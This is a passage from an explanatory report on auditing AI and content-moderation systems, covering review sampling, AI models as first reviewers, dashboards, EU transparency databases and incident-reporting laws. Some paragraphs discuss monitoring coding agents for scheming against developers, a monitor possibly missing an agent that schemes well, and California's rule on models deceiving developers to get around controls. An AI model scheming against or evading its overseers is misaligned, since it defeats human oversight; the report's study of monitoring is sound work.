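The researchers tested the rule on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had planted errors in half of the answers, and reviewers could read only 144. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors in the review-value queue, compared with about 43 in the risk-only queue. After correction, 71.6% of all the errors remained with review-value ranking and 88.1% with risk-only ranking.

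Weighted by severity, however, the review-value queue left more error unread than the risk-only queue did. It also skipped every "scope distortion" (an answer that stretches a claim beyond what the evidence covers) because these are hard to correct. The researchers themselves assigned each type of error an ease of correction, and have not checked these values against human reviewers. This ordering may suit a team that wants to clear as many errors as possible, but an auditor should be careful with it. The outdated page in the benefits office's rulebook took far more work to find than a misread payslip would have, and it affected 24 people.

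### Finding out what the monitor misses

All of these rules order cases that the monitor has already flagged. The 10 violations it misses each day are among the 995,000 conversations that nobody opens. Reviewers who read only flagged cases can measure the monitor's precision but not its sensitivity. If the service also retrains the monitor on their verdicts, a new kind of violation that scores low never gets a verdict, so the retrained monitor will probably score it low too.

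*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok moderation system in which a lightweight filter compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and drops 97.5% of the traffic. A larger AI model then judges the rest. In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more moderation actions, and precision rose by 19%. However, the researchers drew the 50,000 videos for their offline test from the filter's output, so the test could not measure how many violations the filter had dropped. They acknowledge that the filter may miss violations. Reviewing a random sample of the discarded videos would give an idea of how many.

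A service can therefore set aside part of its reviewers' time, say 200 of the 2,000 daily reads, for cases drawn at random from everything the monitor did not flag. It can then combine the two kinds of reading to estimate the total number of violations, provided that it knows how likely it was to pick each case. Each violation found counts as one over its chance of selection:

estimated total = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over all violations found

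Suppose a different service, also with a million conversations, reads 500 of its 5,000 high-score cases and 1,000 of the other 995,000.

| Group | Cases | Read | Violations found | Each counts as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| All others | 995,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 995 | 995 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 51 | | **1,495** |

Ignoring the weights would turn 51 violations in 1,500 reads into a rate of 3.4%, and wrongly suggest that the service has 34,000 violations a day. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single conversation accounts for two thirds of it. If the reviewers had happened to miss that conversation, the estimate would have been 500, and with one more like it, 2,490. A 95% confidence interval that accounts for this chance variation runs from roughly 525 to 6,000. Pooling a month of such samples would narrow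 it a lot.

Pinterest has used a refined version of this method every day for more than a year, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and every item has a small minimum chance, even if it has no score. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

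Favoring cases with high risk scores makes estimates more precise only up to a point. In the simulation, sampling in proportion to the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than proportional sampling did, because a few low-score violations with very large weights dominated the result. With a less accurate score, the estimates became less precise but stayed correct on average, which is useful because risk scores tend to become outdated. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

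### How many random cases are enough?

Reviewers will often read a random sample and find no violations. By the rule of three, they can then conclude with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases they read. If the rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3.

If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations and find no violations, they can therefore rule out only rates above 0.3%. At a million conversations a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 violations a day. The monitor in the first example misses 10 violations among about 995,000 unflagged conversations, or roughly 1 in 100,000. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take 20 reviewers 150 working days if they did nothing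 else.

Checking the second filter takes much less reading. Each day it discards about 4,768 flagged cases, 18 of which are real violations. Reading about 800 of the discarded cases at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation and takes one reviewer eight days. A service with several filters can use some of its random reads to check what each filter discards.

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they miss half, the true rate could be twice the rule's upper limit.

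### AI models as first reviewers

An AI model can read 300,000 conversations in a day, which makes reviews of that size practical. Dobi and colleagues report that using a model instead of human reviewers to label Pinterest's samples cut the cost by more than 90% and the time by a factor of about 15. In the company's own tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers' accuracy.

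False alarms matter here too, even when the only aim is to count violations. Suppose 0.1% of items are violations, and the model catches 90% of them but also mislabels 0.1% of harmless items. It will report a rate of about 0.19%, nearly double the truth. If the error rates are known, a standard formula corrects the figure:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

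Here that gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%. But the correction is only as accurate as the two error rates. Pinterest estimates them by sending humans a random part of each day's sample, and when a measured rate jumps, experts first check the few violations that contribute most to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* notes that conversations suggesting psychosis or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported numbers.

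For the chatbot service, a model with that 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 300 harmless conversations among 300,000 random ones, along with up to 3 real violations. People could read all of those in a day or two. This shortcut works only if the model catches violations that the monitor misses. If both are built on similar models, they may well miss the same ones, and finding no violations would then be worthless as evidence. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model. At least part of the answer is that people have to keep reading some cases that neither system flagged.

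Models can also decide cases themselves and send reviewers only the doubtful ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a division of labour in which models settle easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons to consider on hard ones. Hard cases are difficult to identify, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional model to estimate the chance that a content-moderation model's answer is right. It uses signals such as the probabilities the moderation model assigned to its possible answers and its stated confidence. On two moderation datasets, this gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. The moderation model could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive, so a senior reviewer would take over,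 or that the policy was unclear, so somebody should rewrite it. Asking the moderation model to reason step by step inflated its confidence, so the researchers left that out of their reported results.

In its simplest form, their rule sends a case to a human when the chance of an error times the cost of an undetected error exceeds the cost of a review. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error, so the simple rule would send a human only cases with more than a 64% chance of error. Their full formula also counts a benefit for each error caught, and the best cut-off in their data was close to 50%.

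Several of the researchers work for Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers, and they priced an undetected error by the revenue lost when customers leave. That may suit an advertising business, but a claimant wrongly refused by the benefits office can't go elsewhere. Under the same method, the cost of her refusal would be near zero, and cases like hers would rarely go to a reviewer. A public body would have to price the error by the claimant's loss.

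The largest published example of an AI reviewing cases before humans do is probably OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor checks each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and assigns it a category and a severity. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that in about five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to humans. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system.

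That is about seven human reviews a day, which a small team can easily manage. None of the conversations reached the highest severity, reserved for conduct such as an agent scheming coherently against its developers. If the reviewer recognised every case, the rule of three would put the rate of such conduct below about 3 in tens of millions, but a monitor might not recognise an agent that schemes well. The deliberate tests help because staff can compare the number of violations they planted with the number the monitor found, at least for the kinds they thought of.

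### When an auditor may stop reading

So far the number of cases has been fixed in advance, but auditors often read a few cases, follow up whatever looks bad, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who recalculates such a test after every case will eventually "find" a fault even if the system is sound.

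This method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the benefits office claims that at most 2% of decisions are wrong in any sizeable group of applicants, and the auditor suspects that the rate for part-time workers is 20%. The auditor starts with 1 unit of play money and reads their cases one at a time. A wrong decision multiplies the money by 10 (20% / 2%), and a correct one by about 0.82 (80% / 98%). If the office's claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money, however they choose the cases, and the chance that they ever reach 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Two wrong decisions among the first nine bring the total to about 24. The auditor may stop there and report the finding, with at most a 5% risk of a false accusation.

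Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of a method for choosing which cases to review, using an AI system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. They had human answers for 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with the humans 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The best version learned to concentrate on the weak categories with no advance information about which they were. In separate simulations, an auditor who already knew where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 cases to establish it.

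A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a planted fault because they seldom looked in the right place. A pass shows that this auditor, using this strategy, would probably not find a fault. It supports a claim about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any fault that exists.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies a test of this kind to check whether an online service really runs the AI model it advertises. In simulations where a substitute handled 30% of the requests, the test caught a different-sized model from the same family after about 28 queries on average, and a distinct model after about 68, with a success rate above 99%. When the substitute differed only in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, the test caught it less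 than 1% of the time within 200 queries. If the test detects nothing, an auditor should report the result as undecided. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies tests that combine several streams of data, which would suit an office with many branches.

### Auditing as risk control

Vadlamani and colleagues want to treat all auditing this way, as a statistical problem of monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty. The auditor keeps updating an estimate of the risk that the system is breaking a stated limit, rather than issuing a one-time verdict, and somebody intervenes when the risk is too high.

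Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office draws 400 decisions at random and finds 10 wrong. That is 2.5%, above the office's 2% limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 4.6%, so the true error rate could be on either side of the limit. The assistant stays in use if the office requires evidence that it has exceeded the limit before withdrawing it, but must be withdrawn if the office requires evidence that it is within the limit before keeping it.

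Statistics can't determine which of these two policies is better. While the error rate is uncertain, the first exposes claimants to wrong refusals and the second gives the office extra work. The second also requires more reading. By the rule of three, reviewers have to read about 150 random decisions, even if they find no errors, before the office can say with 95% confidence that the assistant's error rate is below 2%. They have to read a new sample after every update that might change the assistant's behaviour.

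The proposal comes from a position paper, which does not test it on a live system. The paper acknowledges that the proposal needs a measurable limit and that safety often has no measurable definition.

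## What can a reporting dashboard show, and how does it mislead?

A dashboard is a regularly updated page of figures about a system in use. Its readers usually can't see the files behind the figures, so a figure such as "error rate: 2.5%" has to come with enough information for them to judge it.

Suppose the benefits office takes a random sample of June's decisions every year, and this year reviewers found 10 wrong among 400. A full entry for that result might look like this:

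| Field | Entry | What readers could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Wrong decision: a reviewer who decides the case again, under the rules in force on the date of application, reaches a different result, amount or duration | They might compare it with an office that counts only wrong refusals |
| Result and denominator | 2.5%: 10 of 400 decisions, drawn at random from 15,700 | They could not tell 10 errors in 400 from 10 in 15,700 |
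| Coverage | All branches, but not the 1,900 part-time workers whose applications human staff handled | They might think the figure covers part-time workers |
| System version | Model release of 20 March; prompt 14; rulebook of 14 May | They might credit or blame the wrong version |
| Time window | Decisions made from 1 to 30 June | They might compare a quiet month with a busy one |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval: 1.2% to 4.6%, ignoring reviewers' own mistakes | They might conclude that the office has broken its 2% limit |
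| Changes to the measure | 14 May: the date of application now decides which earnings limit applies. Earlier figures use the old rule | They might take a change of rule for a change in quality |

A dashboard's error rate can fall because the system handles fewer kinds of cases, which is easy to overlook. If the assistant gets 7% of part-time workers' applications wrong and 2.5% of everyone else's, and part-time workers make up about a tenth of applicants, the overall error rate is about 3%. When the service manager moved part-time workers' applications to human staff, the dashboard's figure would have dropped to 2.5% with no change in the software.

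Practitioners often do not record uncertainty. A participant in workshops that Rao and colleagues ran said that recording it was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

### What public registers contain

The simplest registers only list which systems an organisation uses. A 2020 executive order requires US federal agencies to publish such an inventory every year, excluding classified or sensitive uses. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools that its agencies report. In a 2026 follow-up to an earlier audit, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. A longer list can still be incomplete, and the record might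 mean that agencies use more tools or report more of them.

An auditor can estimate how much is missing from an inventory by looking for tools independently. If visits to a few typical agencies turn up 40 tools and the inventory lists 30 of them, the inventory probably covers about three quarters of all tools. This coverage estimate is too high if the tools that agencies forget to report are also the ones an auditor is likely to miss.

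An inventory shows little about how a tool behaves. The EU has a much more detailed register, though it covers content moderation rather than AI specifically. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms that restrict a user's content to give the user a "statement of reasons" and to send it, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in one 180-day period, and platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

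The database doesn't contain the restricted content or the user's options for redress. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the dashboard has no filter for country or language, and individual statements disappear from the search page after six months. Platforms file a statement only when they restrict something, so the database doesn't record harmful posts they missed. A few marketplaces dominate the totals. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a personal data project, puts Google Shopping's product delistings at hundreds of millions a month. A jump in the total may therefore have nothing to do with social media.

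AI companies choose what to put on their dashboards. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) gave scores on four kinds of test: whether a model refuses forbidden requests, withstands attempts to trick it, gets facts right, and obeys the right instructions when several conflict. OpenAI described these as a snapshot and a subset of its tests. The scores come from test prompts, so they don't show how often the faults occur in live use. OpenAI also ran the factual tests on models that could not browse the web, and expected browsing to improve some of the scores. A user whose chatbot can search the web is using a different system from the one tested.

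Anthropic reports on enforcement instead. The figures below come from four editions of its hub: *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January and July 2026 editions of the same page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
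| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period. The hub gives neither the total number of accounts nor the rules that banned users broke, so a reader can't tell whether misuse increased, the number of users grew or Anthropic's detection improved. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, which might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them. The share of all bans that were wrong is unknown, because most banned users never appeal and those who do are probably not typical.

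The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose. According to its 2024 edition, as quoted by Rao and colleagues, companies still share too little information about how customers use their models. The Index does not measure safety, so a company could raise its score by publishing a frank account of poor safeguards.

### Do the records agree with each other?

Large platforms must also publish a report on their moderation every six months, which researchers can compare with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison using 630 million statements that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. It counts restrictions that the platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their own terms. The two sources should give roughly the same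 numbers.

| Platform | In the platform's own report | In the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |

For actions that began with a notice about illegal content, Snapchat's mismatch was in the opposite direction, with 2,961 in its report and about 1.76 million in the database. X filed nothing on 52 days. Its median delay between making a decision and filing it was 31 days, although the law requires platforms to file without undue delay.

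Trujillo and colleagues can't say which source is right, or whether the platforms made errors or interpreted the categories differently. They also can't detect actions missing from both sources. But they found that answers from the two sources can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Denominators can be wrong too. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Google, its owner, attributes part of the overcount to people who use several devices. If a regulator divided Dutch complaints by that figure, the result would be less than half the true complaint rate.

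These weaknesses can make the data inconclusive. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions to see whether platforms had adjusted their moderation around the 2024 European elections. The researchers could not tell whether platforms had failed to adjust, had left gaps in their reporting, or had made changes that the database's design hides.

The wording of individual statements is often no better. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule, although the form has a field for this. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding.

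### More reports, same number of violations

Suppose a chatbot service has 100 true violations in March and another 100 in April. In March its monitor has a sensitivity of 30%, so reviewers confirm 30 cases. The service then installs a monitor with a sensitivity of 60%, and reviewers confirm 60 cases in April. The dashboard shows violations doubling, although the true number stayed the same and the service caught 30 more of them.

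If the dashboard gives the sensitivity next to the count, a reader can correct for the change:

estimated violations = confirmed cases / sensitivity

Dividing each month's count by the monitor's sensitivity gives 30 / 0.3 = 100 violations in March and 60 / 0.6 = 100 in April. The service has to estimate the sensitivity, for example by planting test cases and seeing how many the monitor flags. If it plants 200 and the monitor flags 60, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 24% to 37%, so the March estimate ranges from about 80 to 125 violations. The planted cases must also resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the service will overestimate the monitor's sensitivity and underestimate the number of violations.

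A falling count can also hide a rise in violations. If true violations double to 200 in May while a faulty update cuts detection sensitivity to 10%, the count drops to 20 and the service looks safer than it has all year. Counts can stay flat because reviewers are at full capacity and the remaining flagged cases are still in the queue.

The child-safety figures on Anthropic's hub are harder to interpret. The company reported 613 pieces of child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2025, and made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. In between, it began using software that recognises previously unknown images, alongside its older method of matching files against the digital fingerprints of known ones. The new software accounts for only 2,018 of the 2026 reports and the old method for 12,614, so better detection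 of unknown images can't explain most of the rise. More users, more uploads or wider use of the old method might, but the hub has no figures on any of these. The three categories it lists add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports without a category.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a check classifies correctly, can hide very low sensitivity. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92% for its automated moderation of user content, but a sensitivity (also called recall) of 0.15%. Together with the precision it reported, these figures imply that about 10,800 in every million items broke the rules and that the software caught about 16 of them. Software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.92% accurate, because nearly all the items followed the rules. For advertisements, YouTube reported a sensitivity of 99.96%. Trujillo and colleagues think that such a large gap raises questions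 about what the figures mean, and YouTube may have calculated them in an unusual way.

### An average can hide a badly served group

The outdated rulebook page caused 24 wrong refusals, which add about 0.1 percentage points to the office's overall error rate, too little to notice when the confidence interval is more than 3 points wide. But all 24 people earned between €500 and €600 a month, and if 120 applicants were in that income range, the assistant wrongly refused one in five of them.

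Splitting the June result by income would not have helped much, because a random sample of 400 would include only about two people from that band. The office has to decide in advance which groups matter and read extra cases from each. It could read all 120 files from this band in a few days, but it can't do that for every possible group, so somebody first has to suspect that a group is badly served.

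EU law tries to make large platforms look for one such problem by requiring them to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. A system that works well in English might do badly in Maltese, and the average might not show it. For the second half of 2025, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute because they can combine several languages, as in Belgium, which has three official ones.

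### When the definition changes

In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 the description also covered breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use its products. Over the same period bans more than doubled, from 690,000 to 1.45 million. If the earlier count left out bans for the added reasons, some of the increase only reflects a change in what Anthropic counts. But the company may have always counted them and only corrected the description. The hub has no note explaining the change, though one sentence would have been enough.

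The child-safety figures changed units as well, from "pieces of content" in 2025 to "reports" in 2026. One report can cover several pieces, so dividing 15,079 by 613 does not give a meaningful growth rate.

The usual remedy is to measure one period under both the old and new rules. When the benefits office's lawyer ruled that the date of application decides which earnings limit applies, some refusals that had counted as correct became errors. Provided the office has kept the files, reviewers could rescore April's decisions on applicants who earned between €500 and €600, the people the ruling affects, and publish the error rates under both rules. Readers could then see how much the ruling alone changes the figure.

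### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. Suppose the ministry promises the benefits office a bonus if claimants win fewer than 3% of their appeals. The office could lower that figure by making better decisions, but also by settling the strongest complaints before they become appeals or making the appeal form hard to find. Similarly, at the service with the improved monitor, a manager whose performance review depends on a low number of confirmed violations has a reason to keep the old monitor.

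Required fields can become targets too. One platform Brandes examined had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts behind its decision. Another said it didn't know the content's date and had copied in the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement. Both statements count as complete in a tally of filled fields. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

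A measure can also stop being informative without anyone gaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* acknowledged that the company's standard test for forbidden content had become nearly saturated, meaning that its models scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer showed whether a new model was safer. Replacing the test makes the scores useful again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, so the company should also run its older models on the new test.

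### Should everyone use the same format?

Since July 2025 the EU has required platforms to use a common template for their moderation reports. Inconsistent reporting had hindered comparison, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* lists the number of decisions on scams and on the protection of minors among the figures people can now easily compare across platforms. The Commission also matched the template's categories to those in the DSA Transparency Database so that others could check the reports against it.

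Outsiders can check what the platforms report. Trujillo and colleagues could use a program to compare eight platforms because the files had the same structure. Earlier researchers had to make such comparisons by hand. Most of the mismatches above were found at little expense, using public data and without the platforms' cooperation.

Comparisons across platforms are less convincing. For the second half of 2025, Pinterest filed about two statements for each of its monthly EU users, and LinkedIn about one for every 300. The platforms differ in what they host, how strictly they police it and probably in what they count as one decision, so this 600-fold gap does not measure how dangerous they are relative to each other. Platforms can also use the same label differently. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as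 fully automated.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus argue in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that the categories raise a similar problem. Social networks, shops, search engines and an encyclopedia all have to choose from the same 17 categories. One is a catch-all for other violations of the platform's terms, and its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Any content a platform's terms prohibit can be described as a violation of those terms, so a platform can often choose the vague category without saying anything false. The catch-all is first on the Commission's list of most reported violations. Ranucci and colleagues also used an AI model to match platforms' terms to the categories, but its matches agreed poorly with a human reader's, so their case rests mainly on the published list. They propose separate lists for different types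 of service, with more compulsory detail.

Automatic checks can miss faulty or false records. Brandes introduced 164 faults, one at a time, into three invented records. Software that checked the records against the required format caught all 51 missing compulsory fields but none of the other 113 faults, which included blank fields and contradictions. Brandes also wrote a complete, well-formed record that was false, and it passed every check. Detecting a false record requires a second source, such as a log that the record's author doesn't control.

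One barrier to common standards, according to Rao and colleagues, is that monitoring depends on how a system is used. A sensible compromise is to standardise how figures are described and let people who know the service choose which figures to report. Any office or company can state a definition, a denominator and a confidence interval, whether it is measuring wrong refusals or missed death threats. Trujillo and colleagues suggest something similar for the EU's template, which they would let platforms extend under fixed conditions when their data don't fit.

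Even well-described figures draw attention to whatever leaves a record. The benefits office can count refusals, appeals and hours of downtime, but not the people who never applied because they heard that a computer makes the decisions. Those people have no case number. To find them, the office would have to compare its applicants with a survey of people out of work, which takes too long for a monthly dashboard.

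## Who has to report failures, and what do the reports miss?

An incident report tells somebody outside the organisation about a failure, so that they can order a repair or warn others. At the benefits office, an outdated rulebook page led to 24 wrong refusals. The provider probably sells the same assistant to other offices, and some of them may also have added a new page without deleting the old one. They will hear about the problem only if somebody is required to report it or chooses to.

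### What EU law would require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, under a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

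The 24 refusals don't fit easily into this list. Nobody died, and the office paid the arrears. The provider could argue that the assistant misapplied a national earnings limit, which is not an EU-law obligation protecting fundamental rights. But suppose nearly all 24 people belonged to one ethnic minority, because a local cleaning firm that employs many of its members pays wages in that range. EU law bans racial discrimination in social security, so the provider would have a much weaker case for not reporting the refusals. A reviewer would have to compare the files to notice the pattern, and the files may not record ethnicity.

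The provider must report once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must also investigate and, until it has informed the authorities, may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The office would be wise to take the same care with evidence, since somebody there deleted the old rulebook page as soon as the reviewer found it.

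A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider therefore usually has to judge whether its own product was to blame. In this case, it could correctly point out that the office had maintained the rulebook.

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 along with a form, the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The form has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date it was detected and the date the manufacturer learned it was reportable. An authority can therefore see how long a fault went unnoticed and how long the provider took to report it.

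None of this binds the assistant's provider yet. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. But the high-risk rules have been postponed, which also delays the reporting duty. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

### Five schemes compared

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports from developers of the largest models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required reports about medical devices for decades, and the requirement covers devices that contain AI.

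| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority | Death or serious harm to health; critical infrastructure; fundamental rights; property or environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
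| EU code of practice, under Article 55 | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to the AI Office | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a breach; 2 for infrastructure | Article 55 has applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that injures someone | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
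| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to a new state office | Close to California's list, after amendment | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| US medical-device reporting | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals; mainly to the FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | In force |

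The deadlines in the EU code and California's SB 53 look similar, but their definitions of a reportable incident matter more. If somebody steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory to the EU code has five days to report the breach. In California the developer may not have to report it at all, because SB 53 counts stolen weights only when the theft results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident without injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

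Only the medical rule covers ordinary malfunctions that have hurt nobody. A manufacturer must consider what would happen if the fault recurred, so a near miss is reportable and a regulator can learn from it before anyone dies. The AI Act's definition depends on harm that has already occurred.

The FDA publishes the reports it receives, with some details removed, in a searchable database called MAUDE, so researchers can study them. California exempts reports from public-records requests. Its Office of Emergency Services is due to publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how many reports developers have filed. Under the EU code, a company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

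### What happened to reports about AI medical devices

Medical devices are the best available test of mandatory reporting, because the rule is old, the reports are public and the FDA publishes a list of devices that use AI. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. That averages just over one report per device in up to 13 years, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports.

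Most of the devices may have worked well, or hospitals may hardly have used them. But a radiologist who misses a tumour after the software missed it might not consider that a software failure. MAUDE has no figures on how often anyone uses a device, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

The reports that are filed often contain too little information to tell whether the AI contributed to the problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices and found that the AI might have contributed in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not include enough information to tell. The share in which the AI might have contributed could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, depending on what those 148 reports left out.

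*More than Algorithms* (2023), by Lyell, Wang and colleagues, examined 266 safety events reported for devices that use machine learning. In 93% of them the problem was in the device, most often in the data it received, such as a poor-quality image. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to harm a patient. Manufacturers file most of the reports in MAUDE and know much more about their devices than about how people use them, so the true share of use problems may well be higher than 7%.

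Late reports are common too. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) studied more than four million manufacturers' reports on devices of all kinds. About 71% arrived within the legal 30 days, and about 9% took more than 180 days. Many of the others lacked usable dates, so it is unclear whether they were late.

It is harder to find out how many events never reach the FDA, because somebody has to look for them independently. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government, looked in 1986 and found that less than 1% of hospitals' device problems reached the FDA. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, partly in response, so the figure can't be assumed to hold today. The finding still shows how little a regulator may hear when the people who see the failures have no duty to report them. At the benefits office, one of the 24 people complained, or about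 4%.

Babic and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a report has to describe an event, with a date and preferably a patient. If a scanner's software slowly becomes less accurate because the hospital's patients are changing, there may be no single malfunction to report. Reports work better for sudden failures, so an organisation has to find slow ones by sampling.

### Databases built from the news

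Some databases collect incident reports that no law requires. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs one called the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, normally a link to a published account. Editors decide whether the account describes an incident and group all accounts of the same event under one number.

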